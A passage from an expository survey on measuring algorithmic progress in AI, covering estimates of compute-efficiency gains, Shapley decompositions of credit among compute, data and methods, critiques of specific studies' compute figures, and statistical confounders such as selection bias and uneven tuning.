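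Much of the difference comes from one threshold, a score of 45, for which required compute fell by a factor of about 30,000 a year, measured over less than seven months. Without that threshold, the weighted average would be about 25. The median is the better summary of these data because it hardly depends on any single line.

After publication, a commenter objected that the result depended on two models trained with very large amounts of compute, Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1-405B. When Scher reran the analysis without them, the weighted figure fell from 57 to 44 and the median stayed at 16, and the commenter withdrew that objection. Scher also deleted a paragraph criticising Epoch AI's capability scores, because he had wrongly believed that some of them used only two benchmarks, when the minimum is four. Neither change affected his headline figures.

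Errors in the compute estimates are a harder weakness to remove. The method always selects the lowest figure available, so the errors don't average out, and one figure that is far too low can set the trend. Early versions of Scher's analysis found that the compute needed fell about 200-fold a year, because of a couple of such errors in the database.

Missing models distort the start of the lines too. In his data, GPT-4 is the first model to pass 5, 10, 15 and 20 points. GPT-3.5 Turbo had already scored 8.3, but nobody outside OpenAI knows its training compute. If it used less than GPT-4, the line for 5 points starts too high and falls too steeply. Missing data can also hide progress if developers keep the training compute of the most efficient later models secret.

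After considering other studies, Scher estimates that the compute needed falls 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a Chinese model released in September 2025, scored 65.9 with an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so he expected some model to reach 65 with about 1.9 × 10²³ by 29 September 2026. The commenter considered the method unreliable but made a similar prediction of 3 × 10²³, a fall of about 13-fold. Scher also expected the mix of tests in the index to change over time, which would make the prediction hard to check.

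### Catching up and advancing the frontier

Scher describes his result as a rate of "catch-up", meaning how quickly the compute needed to reach a capability falls once someone has reached it. The other rate people care about is how quickly the best models would improve if compute stayed constant and only the methods got better. Researchers can observe catch-up directly, but they have to infer progress at the frontier from a slope such as k, because it depends on how well the methods of 2023 would have worked with the compute of 2025.

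There are good reasons to expect catch-up to be faster. A follower already knows that the goal is achievable, may know how the leader achieved it, and can train on the leader's outputs. But if extra compute brings sharply diminishing returns at the frontier, matching an improvement in methods there would take an enormous amount of compute, and the measured efficiency gain would be large.

This difference explains part of the gap between Scher's 16 to 60 and the Rosetta Stone study's 6, since that study's main estimate follows the most capable models and excludes distilled ones. Which rate matters depends on the question. *The Closing Window* (August 2026), a policy paper, discusses rules that apply to training runs above a compute threshold. The catch-up rate matters here because if less and less compute is enough to train a dangerous model, regulators have to keep lowering the threshold,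 and eventually such training could fit on small clusters that nobody monitors. The paper cites a range of 3 to 60 times a year, but the 3 comes from the 2024 perplexity study. That figure is probably too low as an estimate of catch-up for recent models, including their post-training, and even Scher's critic thought so.

### Measuring capability by the length of tasks

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, replaced benchmark scores with time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. The evaluation organisation METR measures it mainly on software tasks. Whitfill and colleagues assume that the time horizon Y depends on effective compute, which is training compute C times the efficiency A of the methods. This gives

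growth of A = (growth of Y) / γ − growth of C

where all growth rates are logarithmic and γ is the percentage increase in time horizon from 1% more training compute.

Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at about 0.454. To illustrate with rounded inputs, the time horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, a logarithmic growth rate of 1.19 a year. Dividing by 0.454 gives 2.62, which corresponds to effective compute growing about 14-fold a year (e^2.62). If actual training compute grew 4-fold a year, better methods supplied the remaining factor of about 3.4. Using the models for which they had both a time horizon and a compute estimate, they estimated this factor at 3.5 a year, with a 95% interval of about 2 to 37.

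The estimate includes improvements from post-training, and long tasks are closer to useful work than exam questions are. But γ comes from just two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, and the estimate depends on it as strongly as the Rosetta Stone study's estimate depends on k. With a γ of 0.35, the illustration above would give about 7 times a year instead of 3.4. This is somewhat worrying because the time horizon levelled off at the highest compute within the two families, probably in part because the larger Llama models were trained on too little text for their size. Adjusting for that improved the fit but did not entirely remove the levelling off.

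### Reasoning models and post-training compute

OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was the first widely available reasoning model. Its developers used reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards successful answers, to teach it to work through problems step by step. In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (August 2025), Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated how much pretraining compute GPT-4o, o1's probable predecessor, would have needed to match o1's benchmark scores. They based the estimates on a curve of benchmark score against pretraining compute, fitted to OpenAI's GPT models. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o would have needed about 9 times as much compute. Across three mathematics and science benchmarks and several pairs of models, the estimates ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central value of about 10.

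This is a one-time gain, so it can't be compared directly with the yearly rates. Only part of it comes from training. Reasoning models also do better because they write more before answering, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes 10 to 20 times as much with extended thinking switched on. Ho and Berg compared it with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which they assumed was nearly the same model without the reasoning training. They found that training and longer thinking contributed about equally, so a tenfold gain would come from multiplying a roughly threefold gain from each. The gain also varies by task, and about a tenth of the benchmarks they examined showed essentially no improvement.

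Estimating the yearly gain from post-training would require knowing how much compute developers spend on it, and they publish very little about this. Ho's survey found only one figure for the yearly gain, an informal estimate of 3 times in Anthropic's safety policy, given with no supporting reasoning.

The missing data also affect the other estimates. Scher's compute figures generally cover only pretraining, while his scores reflect the finished models. He believes that post-training added less than 10% to the compute for the vast majority of them, in which case the omission hardly matters, but he names Grok 4 as an exception. If a developer uses as much compute for post-training as for pretraining but the database records only the latter, the model looks twice as efficient as it is. As post-training compute grows, this error also grows and appears in the trend as software progress.

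### Prices and working time

Some researchers avoid training compute altogether. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, measured how much a customer pays to reach a given benchmark score. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest price any provider charged for them, with prices from April 2024 to late 2025, and fitted

log(price) = β₀ + β₁ · logit(score) + β₂ · t

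where t is time and the logit function stretches out scores near 0 and 100%. For models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score, the price of a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year.

Part of that fall comes from cheaper chips and from competition cutting profit margins, rather than from better methods. To remove these effects, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at models with downloadable weights, which should sell close to cost because any company can host them, and divided out the fall in hardware prices. The remaining fall was about 3-fold a year. The rate varies a lot by performance level. Prices fell 31-fold a year for the highest band of GPQA Diamond scores, but only 1.7-fold for the lowest. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, they had too little data to rule out zero progress.

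Scher calculated that the price per token at a given score fell about 82-fold a year, but newer models use many more tokens per answer, so the price per answer fell more slowly. In the latest estimate, from September 2026, David Roodman and Lynette Bye of Epoch AI put the fall in AI's price at 13-fold a year.

Even a perfectly adjusted price measures how efficiently a model runs, which can improve while training efficiency gets worse. A developer can train a small model on far more text than is optimal under the scaling law. This takes more compute than training a larger model of equal ability, but less to produce each answer afterwards. So although the estimate here and the one from the perplexity study are both 3 times a year, their agreement doesn't confirm either number.

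Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, measured people's working time instead. He randomly assigned more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers to work with one of 13 language models or without one. Time per task fell by about 8% for each year later that a model was released. In a separate regression, it fell by about 6% for each tenfold increase in training compute. Since compute in his sample grew about 6-fold a year, he attributed 4.8 of the 8.3 percentage points to compute and the remaining 3.5 to "algorithmic progress". The paper's discussion gives this split as 58% and 42%, but its abstract gives 56% and 44%.

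Random assignment makes the comparison between groups of workers fair, but it doesn't separate compute from methods, because the 13 models differ in both. The compute regression leaves out the release date, so its estimate of the compute effect probably includes some of the gain from newer methods. The estimate is also very imprecise, since an effect this large would arise by chance about 31% of the time if compute made no difference (p ≈ 0.31). The remaining gain includes people getting better at using the models as well as improvements in the models. Merali's result is a share of the time saved, not a fall in required compute. To convert it, one can calculate how much extra compute would save the same 3.5 points, which gives about 3.8 times a year (10^(0.035/0.0608)). The true figure could be almost anything because the compute effect might be zero, even though this estimate is close to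 others.

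## Dividing credit among compute, data and algorithms

The share of AI's improvement that came from better methods depends on both the yearly rate of software progress and how quickly developers added compute. Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a given result to a third each year. If developers also use 4 times as much compute each year, effective compute grows 12-fold, and better methods account for 44% of that growth on a logarithmic scale (ln 3 / ln 12). If developers use only 1.5 times as much each year, better methods account for 73%.

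Ho and colleagues estimated that efficiency rose 22,000-fold and compute grew a million-fold from 2014 to 2023. By the same calculation, compute gets about 58% of the credit and methods about 42%. The division is simple because effective compute is the product of compute and efficiency, so their logarithms add up. Performance is harder to divide because the benefit of a better method can depend on how much compute a developer has, in which case part of the improvement comes from the two together.

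### The Shapley decomposition

Suppose extra compute alone would cut a model's log perplexity by 0.6, better algorithms alone would cut it by 0.2, and both together cut it by 1.0. The separate effects add up to only 0.8, so the credit each gets depends on which is counted first, and either order correctly describes the improvement. Counting compute first gives compute 0.6 and algorithms the remaining 0.4. Counting algorithms first gives algorithms 0.2 and compute 0.8.

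The Shapley decomposition, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members, averages each cause's contribution over the possible orders of adding the causes. Compute's share is (0.6 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.7, and algorithms' share is (0.4 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.3. With three causes, there are six orders to average. The shares always add up to the whole, and two causes with identical effects get identical shares.

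However, splitting the extra 0.2 evenly is a convention, and the shares don't predict what would have happened without one of the causes. Without the extra compute, 0.8 of the improvement would have been lost, and without the better algorithms, 0.4 would have been lost, which together is more than the whole improvement.

The interaction also depends on the scale of measurement. If the starting perplexity is 100, compute alone lowers it to 54.9, algorithms alone to 81.9, and both together to 36.8. The separate reductions of 45.1 and 18.1 add up to the joint reduction of 63.2, so the interaction is practically zero on this scale. The shares of credit hardly change in this example (71% and 29%), but they can change more in others.

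### Image recognition, where the method began

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, first used the Shapley decomposition to divide credit for AI progress. They collected more than a hundred image classifiers tested on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, and estimated each one's training compute. They took at most three models from any paper and left out later re-implementations of old models, which could benefit from newer software. Their formula for accuracy P, leaving out random error, is

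P = σ(C) × σ(D)

C = α₁ + α_year(Y − 2012) + α_compute · ln(compute)

D = β₁ + β_year(Y − 2012) + β_data · ln(images)

where σ is again an S-shaped function from 0 to 1 and Y is the year. Because the two terms multiply, a model with very little compute stays inaccurate however many images it trains on. As in the later language study, the coefficients on the year stand for better methods. The halving time for compute is ln 2 × α_compute/α_year, and the fitted values of 0.154 and 0.159 give about 8 months. The average over repeated resampling of the data was 8.95 months, with a 95% interval of 3.6 to 25.4.

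One reason for fitting a formula was that the simpler method, tracking the compute needed to reach a fixed accuracy, gives results that depend heavily on the accuracy chosen. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that the compute needed halved every 7.7 months at 60% accuracy, every 5.4 months at 84% and every 0.7 months at 88%. Old methods can reach an easy target with moderately more compute, so better methods look less important. If old methods can't reach a hard target at any realistic scale, better methods get nearly all the credit.

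The shares come from comparing the formula's predictions for pairs of well-known models:

| Comparison | Algorithms | Compute | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet to ResNeXt-101 | 70.6% | 29.3% | No increase |
| AlexNet to ViT-e | 41.6% | 43.6% | 14.8% |
| ResNeXt-101 to ViT-e | 30.3% | 41.6% | 28.1% |
| ResNeXt-101 to BiT-L | 24.9% | 49.8% | 25.4% |

Across all the pairs, algorithms account for about 25 to 70% of the improvement, and data accounts for 10 to 30% where the later model used more images. The paper's summary puts compute at 30 to 55%, although no listed pair is above 50%. Epoch AI condensed these ranges to roughly 45% compute, 45% algorithms and 10% data. That is a fair description of the full period, but the split depends on the starting point. In the table, starting from the later ResNeXt-101 instead of AlexNet, the leading model of 2012, lowers the share for algorithms by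 11 percentage points. The scale of measurement matters much less. When Erdil and Besiroglu repeated the calculation in log-odds instead of accuracy, the share for algorithms changed by less than two points for every pair.

### The shares for language models

Ho and colleagues applied the same decomposition to their fit for language models, using predicted perplexity. They found that scaling accounted for 60 to 95% of the improvement and algorithms for 5 to 40%. Scaling includes both larger networks and more text, so it corresponds to compute and data together in the image study.

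| Comparison | Larger network | More text | Scaling in total | Better methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network (2012) to LSTM (2016) | 12.7% | 46.5% | 59% | 41% |
| Recurrent network (2012) to GPT-3 | 48.6% | 32.4% | 81% | 19% |
| Transformer (2018) to GPT-2 (2019) | 48.7% | 46.3% | 95% | 5% |

The formula behind these figures accounts for better methods only through a model's publication date, so GPT-2 gets credit for about a year of average progress, whatever its developers changed. For the step from the 2016 LSTM to the 2018 Transformer, methods get only 21% of the credit, even though that step includes the largest architectural change of the period.

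Ho and colleagues estimated the Transformer's contribution in a separate fit that allowed loss to be lower by the same percentage for every Transformer. The estimated reduction was 4.6%, which at 10²⁵ FLOP is equivalent to using 7.2 times as much compute (95% interval 3.3 to 45.7). On a logarithmic scale, this is about a fifth of the 22,000-fold gain, or nearly two years of progress at the average rate.

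In both the image and the language study, algorithms get a smaller share of the credit in later comparisons. Their share can shrink even when methods improve as fast as before, if spending on compute grows faster. Ho and colleagues think this is the most likely explanation, and they found no slowdown in methods after the Transformer appeared.

### Adding the developer to the regression

The two earlier decompositions assume that all developers are equally good at a given date. Matthias Mertens, Natalia Fischl-Lanzoni and Neil Thompson of MIT dropped that assumption in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (February 2026). They analysed the scores of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. Most of the models come from a public leaderboard for downloadable models, where many entries are fine-tuned versions of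 the same base model. About 770 entries derive from only 211 base models, so the sample contains much less independent information on compute than its size suggests.

Their regression is

ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β_c · log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

where y is the score, corrected for random guessing. The left side is the log-odds of a correct answer. The period effects compare models released from October 2023 to June 2024, and from July 2024 to March 2025, with those from the year before. The developer effects cover ten large developers and groups of smaller ones. The remainder is whatever is specific to one model, including errors in its compute figure.

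The compute coefficient is 0.789, so ten times as much compute raises the log-odds by 0.79, enough to lift a score from 50% to 69%. Any other effect δ can then be converted into the compute that would have had the same effect:

M = 10^(δ/β_c)

The last period has an effect of 0.692, so the study's estimate of progress shared by all developers is 10^(0.692/0.789), or about 7.5-fold. The midpoints of the first and last periods are about 19.5 months apart, so this is about 3.5-fold a year, close to several estimates in the previous section.

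That closeness isn't strong evidence, because the whole gain came between the first and middle periods. The middle period's effect is 0.702, slightly above the last one's. The conversion is also sensitive to β_c. The same period effect would mean a 47-fold gain if β_c were 0.41 and a 4-fold gain if it were 1.17, the ends of its approximate 95% interval. The estimate varies similarly with model size. The published coefficients imply a shared gain of 1.7-fold among major developers' smaller models and 51-fold among their larger ones.

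The "secret sauce" in the title refers to the developer effects, which range up to about 61-fold. Microsoft and Nvidia use compute about 60 times as efficiently as small developers, while DeepSeek uses it only 2.3 times as efficiently. The estimates for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are all positive, but too imprecise to show that these companies have an advantage. The study therefore finds large differences between developers, but it doesn't show that the companies with the best models have better methods than the rest.

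Models from the same developer also differ widely. After the regression controls for compute, period and developer, models at the 90th percentile are 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th. Some of this spread arises because some experiments worked better than others, and some because a model tuned for another task can score poorly on MMLU-Pro without being badly made. On MATH Level 5, a hard mathematics benchmark, the spread is 186-fold and the shared gain is 11-fold.

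### Three questions with different answers

Mertens and colleagues use this regression to explain why models differ from each other, why the best models got better, and how small models came to match older large ones. Compute plays a different role in each explanation.

| Question | Compute | Shared progress | Developer | Specific to the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why do the 809 scores differ? (share of variance) | 32% | About 21% together with developer | See left | 47% |
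| Why did the best score rise? (change in log-odds) | +2.9 | +0.7 | +0.3 | −1.3 |
| How did a smaller model reach the same score? (change in log-odds) | −1.4 | +0.7 | +0.8 | 0.0 |

They divided the variance using a Shapley decomposition, which adds compute, period and developer to the regression in every order and averages how much each improves the fit. The resulting shares depend on which models are in the sample. Models at the 95th percentile of compute used 1,321 times as much as those at the 5th, and this wide range raises compute's share. If every model had been trained with the same amount of compute, compute would explain none of the variance, even if its effect on performance were just as strong. Shared progress gets little credit partly because the sample covers only two and a half years.

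For the frontier, Mertens and colleagues compared the best model of the first period, Llama 2 70B, with the best of the last, GPT-4.5. The score rose from 30.2% to 84.6%, or by 2.5 in log-odds. This regression has no interactions in log-odds, so the contributions add up without averaging. Compute contributes 2.9, more than the entire rise. The last term is negative, which means that GPT-4.5 was inefficient for an OpenAI model of its time.

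The study's best-known figures, that scale explains 77% of Llama 2 70B's performance and 88% of GPT-4.5's, are shares of each model's score, not of the improvement between them. Calculating such a share requires choosing an amount of compute to count as zero, because a logarithm has no natural starting point. The published percentages seem to imply a zero near 10¹⁸ FLOP. With a zero at 10²² FLOP, a rough calculation gives about 52% and 81%. The contributions to growth don't depend on this choice, so they are better evidence.

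The comparison at a roughly fixed score is between Google's Flan-UL2, which scored 16.6% with 10^23.1 FLOP, and Nvidia's Minitron 4B, which scored 18.0% with 10^21.4 FLOP. Compute fell 50-fold, so its contribution is negative, and better methods account for all of the progress. Shared progress and Nvidia's own advantage contributed about equally. But Nvidia made Minitron 4B by cutting down and distilling a 15-billion-parameter model, and the 10^21.4 FLOP excludes the compute used to train that larger model.

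Including small developers raises the reduction in compute from 50-fold to about 8,000-fold. Searching for the smallest model that reaches a score selects the most favourable cases, which can be far from typical in a sample where efficiency varies this much.

### How much compute GPT-4.5 took

Mertens and colleagues conclude from the frontier result that no company or country is likely to keep its lead in AI without superior access to compute. That result depends heavily on the figure for GPT-4.5's training compute, which OpenAI has never published. The study puts it at 10^27.6 FLOP, or about 4 × 10²⁷, by multiplying estimates of the model's parameters and training tokens from the website LifeArchitect.ai.

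Alan D. Thompson (2026), who runs the site and is not the Thompson of the MIT study, says he bases such estimates on prices, known hardware, rumours, disclosures from inside companies and jumps in benchmark scores, including MMLU-Pro. Using benchmark scores makes the argument partly circular, because a high score leads to a high compute estimate, which the regression then uses to explain the score. He gives a range of about a factor of two around his figures for parameters or tokens. His estimate of 3 trillion parameters for Grok 3 matched what xAI's chief executive later disclosed, so the method can work, at least for parameters.

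The study's figure for GPT-4.5, though, is very hard to believe. According to *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, a researcher at Epoch AI estimated that even a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would need at least 200,000 GPUs, and that OpenAI had about 500,000 in total at the start of 2025. A run four times as large would need around 800,000 GPUs to finish in the same time.

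In an analysis of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI estimates that the company trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. If the chips ran at 40% of their peak speed of about 10¹⁵ operations per second, training used between 1.2 × 10²⁶ and 5.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI's separate list of large models gives 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about one-sixtieth of the figure in the study. That estimate is also poorly suited to this purpose because Epoch AI inferred it from benchmark scores.

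The regression's coefficient of 0.789 makes it easy to calculate what each figure would do to the frontier result:

| Basis for GPT-4.5's compute | FLOP | Compute's contribution to the rise of 2.5 | Share of the rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mertens and colleagues | 4.0 × 10²⁷ | 2.9 | 115% |
| Hardware, high end | 5.7 × 10²⁶ | 2.3 | 89% |
| Hardware, low end | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 1.7 | 68% |
| Benchmark scores | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | 1.5 | 59% |

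Compute is the largest single contributor in every row, but it no longer accounts for the entire rise with a realistic compute estimate. GPT-4.5's apparent inefficiency also shrinks, and it disappears with the lowest estimate. This suggests that much of the study's −1.3 comes from an error in the compute estimate.

The coefficient is also uncertain. It is 0.467 among the 61 larger models from major developers, and with that value, scale accounts for only 1.7 of the 2.5, even using the original compute figure. The two corrections shouldn't simply be combined, because overestimating the compute of the largest models would itself lower this coefficient.

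### The check without closed models

Because the estimates for closed models were uncertain, Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the 16 models that relied on them. The best remaining model, DeepSeek-V3, scored 73.2%. They report that scale still dominates, contributing 1.5 in log-odds. The table behind this result contains a mistake, since its four contributions add up to 1.2 but the total is given as 2.5. The scores themselves imply a rise of 1.8.

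The study's compute figure for DeepSeek-V3 has a more serious problem. The model is a mixture of experts, a network that processes each token with only some of its parameters, in this case 37 billion of 671 billion. Its developers trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The study lists its compute as 10^25.8 FLOP, which is what 6ND gives with all 671 billion parameters. With only the 37 billion parameters used per token, the result is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, or about one-eighteenth as much.

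That correction lowers compute's contribution from 1.5 to about 0.5, or a quarter of the rise. This share is approximate, because correcting all such models and refitting the regression would also change the coefficient. Still, the check can't support the claim that scale dominates at the frontier. The same error may explain why DeepSeek, known for efficient training, ranks as the least efficient of the ten large developers. It could also have inflated the figure for GPT-4.5, if OpenAI built that model in the same way.

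### After March 2025

Mertens and colleagues' sample ends just after GPT-4.5's release. They excluded ten reasoning models, including o1, because the data don't include the compute these models use while answering. When they added the models back, scale explained less of the progress at the frontier, though it remained the largest factor.

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that GPT-5, released in August 2025, very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, even though it was better at many useful tasks, such as coding. OpenAI had concentrated on post-training a smaller model. Compute's contribution to the step from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 is therefore negative, as it was for Minitron 4B, and all the credit goes to better methods. Most of the leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute, according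 to the same analysis. At 0.79 log-odds per tenfold increase, a threefold increase adds only about 0.38, which would raise a score from 50% to 59%.

GPT-5's smaller training run doesn't mean that OpenAI needed less compute to develop it. Epoch AI puts the company's spending on compute for research and training at about $5 billion in 2024 and a projected $9 billion in 2025, and much of this paid for experiments. None of the decompositions above includes the compute used for experiments, so any improvement it made possible counts as better methods.

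## Confounders in published results

The estimates in the previous sections all use models as their developers built them. No experimenter set the compute, training text or tuning effort, so the effect of anything that changed along with the methods can be mistaken for software progress.

### Time and compute rising together

Newer models have usually had more compute and more data as well as better methods. Ho and colleagues list this among the limitations of their perplexity study, and a small calculation shows how much it matters. Suppose training sets grow at a logarithmic rate of 0.9 a year (about 2.5-fold) and the logarithm of the loss falls by 0.072 a year. If every model lies exactly on that trend, all of the following explanations fit equally well:

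| Data exponent β | Yearly fall due to more data | Yearly fall left for better methods | Implied yearly gain in data efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.018 | 0.054 | 15-fold |
| 0.04 | 0.036 | 0.036 | 2.5-fold |
| 0.06 | 0.054 | 0.018 | 1.35-fold |
| 0.08 | 0.072 | 0 | None |

The second row has the coefficients of the perplexity study. Only models trained on unusually large or small amounts of data for their date provide evidence for distinguishing the rows. If date and log data size have a correlation of 0.9, the variance of the estimated exponent is about five times what it would be if they were uncorrelated, since 1/(1 − 0.9²) is about 5.3.

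This collinearity widens the interval without biasing the estimate, and it makes the other errors in this section more damaging. Adding more models from the same trend narrows the interval only slowly. Small models with new methods would help, and many exist. Large models with old methods would also help, but there are very few because nobody wants to pay for one. As Epoch AI's survey points out, published data can't show how GPT-4 would have performed with ten times the compute and the techniques of its own time.

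One version of the problem biases estimates of progress upward. Gundlach and colleagues note that the compute budgets of notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year. If an invention saves more at larger scale, its savings grow every year along with the budgets, even if nobody invents anything else. A formula with fixed exponents counts this growth as yearly progress, so it overstates how quickly efficiency would improve at constant compute. Checking for this bias requires models that use older methods and span a wide range of compute, and Ho and colleagues had too few such models to try this in the Rosetta Stone study.

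### Developers choose their own scale

The perplexity study assumes that all developers' methods are equally good at a given date. Whitfill asks what happens if some methods are better than others and developers decide how much data and compute to use after seeing how well their methods work in small experiments.

He keeps the study's scaling law but adds a term ε to each developer's data efficiency, which becomes e^(β′(Y − Y₀) + ε). The new term is the developer's advantage or disadvantage relative to the average trend. It averages zero and by construction has no correlation with the date. To keep the algebra short, he treats the network as unlimited in size and sets the irreducible loss to zero, which leaves

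ln L = ln B − β ln D − β_year(Y − Y₀) − βε

The researcher sees L, D and Y but not ε. If ε is correlated with ln D, a regression of loss on data and date gives the wrong β, because it mixes the effect of more data with the effect of being a better or worse developer. In a large sample, the error in the estimated rate of progress is

bias = −(r + g) × c / (v + c)

Here r is the true rate β_year/β, g is the yearly growth of ln D, v is the variance of ln D after removing its time trend, and c is the covariance between ln D and ε. If v + c is positive, the bias has the opposite sign to c.

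If c is negative, developers with more data tend to have worse methods. More data then seems to help less than it does, so the estimated β is too small. Growing datasets therefore explain too little of the fall in loss over time, and the estimated β_year is too large. Both errors raise the estimated rate, β_year/β.

With a true rate of 0.45, data growth of 0.9 a year and a residual variance of 4, a covariance of −1 gives a bias of −1.35 × (−1)/3 = +0.45, so the estimate is 0.90, twice the truth. A covariance of +1 gives −1.35 × 1/5 = −0.27, and the estimate is 0.18. These covariances are not extreme. With a correlation of 0.5 in either direction, they only require that a developer one standard deviation above average uses data 2.7 times as efficiently. Halving the residual variance shows how collinearity makes selection bias worse:

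| Covariance c | Estimate if v = 4 | Estimate if v = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.90 | 1.80 |
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| +1 | 0.18 | 0.00 |

Whitfill also ran a simulation with the real dataset sizes and dates from the perplexity study. He set β to 0.37 and the true rate to 0.45, generated random values of ε with a chosen correlation to ln D, and fitted the regression 1,000 times for each correlation. With a correlation of +0.5, the regression estimated a rate of 16.5% a year instead of the true 45%. With a correlation of −0.5, it estimated 93%. These percentages are logarithmic rates, so 45% a year means growth by a factor of 1.57 each year. He warns against taking the magnitudes too seriously because they depend on how much developers differ, which he had to assume.

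Either sign is plausible for c. A company that can collect and process an enormous dataset probably has good engineers for everything else too, which would make c positive. But a company with better methods may not need as much data, which would make c negative. In Whitfill's example, Anthropic and xAI are competing to release the best product, and Anthropic has no reason to pay for a massive dataset if its methods are good enough to win with a modest one.

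The perplexity data give another reason to suspect a negative covariance. Some models trained only on the small training set that comes with the test text, while others trained on large general corpora. A token from the same source as the test text helps more on the test than a token of general text, so the models with little data had more suitable data. However, general corpora also became more common over time, which would make later methods look worse and lower the estimate. Ho and colleagues consider the net direction ambiguous.

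### The "factor of nine"

To roughly estimate the bias, Whitfill compares the data exponent of about 0.37 from controlled experiments with the 0.04 in the perplexity study. The experiments hold methods fixed, so selection can't affect their exponent. If 0.37 and the study's β_year are both right, the study overstates progress in data efficiency by a factor of about nine. Its yearly gain in compute efficiency would then drop from 2.6-fold to about 1.2-fold, lower than even the controlled experiments suggest. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument. Anson Ho, in his survey for Epoch AI, called the criticism "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" of his own paper.

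The two exponents don't measure the same thing, though. The 0.37 describes how quickly the loss above an irreducible floor shrinks, while the 0.04 comes from a formula with no floor. Where a floor exists, the total loss falls more and more slowly as it gets closer to it. The refitted scaling law of Besiroglu and colleagues is

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

The percentage fall in total loss from 1% more data is 0.3658 times the data term's share of the total loss. It comes to:

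| Training tokens | Unlimited network size | One parameter per 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁹ | 0.135 | 0.100 |
| 10¹⁰ | 0.074 | 0.061 |
| 10¹¹ | 0.036 | 0.033 |

Under Whitfill's simplifying assumption of unlimited network size, the ninefold gap shrinks to 3.4-fold at 10⁹ tokens and 1.8-fold at 10¹⁰, and disappears at 10¹¹. The floor could therefore explain between about half of the gap (on a logarithmic scale) and all of it, without any selection bias.

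This comparison is rough. The 0.04 applies to only one of the two terms in the perplexity study's formula, and the other term makes up about half of the fitted loss, so the slope of total loss in that fit is closer to 0.02. The gaps between that slope and the right-hand column are about 5, 3 and 1.6. The floor also differs between texts. Hoffmann and colleagues' runs used at least 5 billion tokens, so the first row is an extrapolation.

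Ho and colleagues' explanation, the limited range of compute in their data, is much the same argument, because the floor flattens the steeper law within that range. They gave little weight to the missing floor itself because adding one left their exponents unchanged. But the fitted floor was almost zero, so the exponents would not be expected to change.

Omitting the floor also biases the estimated rate of progress less than it biases the exponents. In the scaling law, data size and date affect the loss only through effective data, so anything that flattens the curve shrinks β and β_year by about the same proportion. Their ratio, which gives the rate of progress, stays roughly the same. This doesn't hold if β_year is measured on total loss and β on loss above the floor, because the two exponents are then on different scales.

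Whitfill's model also implies that selection can't explain the whole gap. Selection changes how the regression divides the yearly fall in loss between data and methods, but not the size of the fall. With data growing at 0.9 a year, as in the first table, that fall is 0.072. If the true β were 0.37, data growth alone would have produced a fall of 0.33, so methods must have become much worse every year. Methods could have improved only if datasets grew by less than about 12% a year.

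The original estimate could still be much too high. With the same assumed data growth, raising β from 0.04 to 0.072 leaves only 0.007 of the yearly fall to be explained by better methods, and the rate drops from 0.9 to 0.1. An exponent that is too low by a factor of 1.8 is therefore enough to overstate the rate ninefold, and a 1.8-fold gap is what remains at 10¹⁰ tokens. Comparing 0.37 with 0.04 gives poor evidence for a factor of nine, but selection bias of that size remains possible.

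### Uneven baselines

A published score reflects how hard the developers worked on a model as well as how good its design is. Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017), in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, tested this on Penn Treebank and WikiText-2, two of the three texts in the perplexity study. They took the LSTM and two newer designs that had apparently beaten it, the recurrent highway network and a network cell found by automated search (NAS). An automatic tuner then chose the settings for all three. The Penn Treebank perplexities, for networks of about 24 million parameters, were:

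| Design | Earlier published result | After retuning |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 78.4 | 58.3 |
| Recurrent highway network | 65.4 | 62.2 |
| NAS cell | 64.0 | 59.7 |

The oldest design, the LSTM, went from last place to first after retuning. Its perplexity fell by 26% with the same basic architecture and number of parameters, about as much as the perplexity study attributes to nearly three years of progress. Part of the gain came from newer techniques that do count as software progress, such as sharing one table of word representations between input and output, which was worth about 5 points. But tuning a typical model also took about 1,500 trial runs, and the usual estimate of training compute includes only the final run.

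If researchers tune their own new designs more carefully than the old designs they compare against, the new designs look better than they are. If tuning effort also rose over the years, the measured trend is too steep, because the older methods could have done better with the compute they had. Correcting this requires retuning the old methods, which means training them again.

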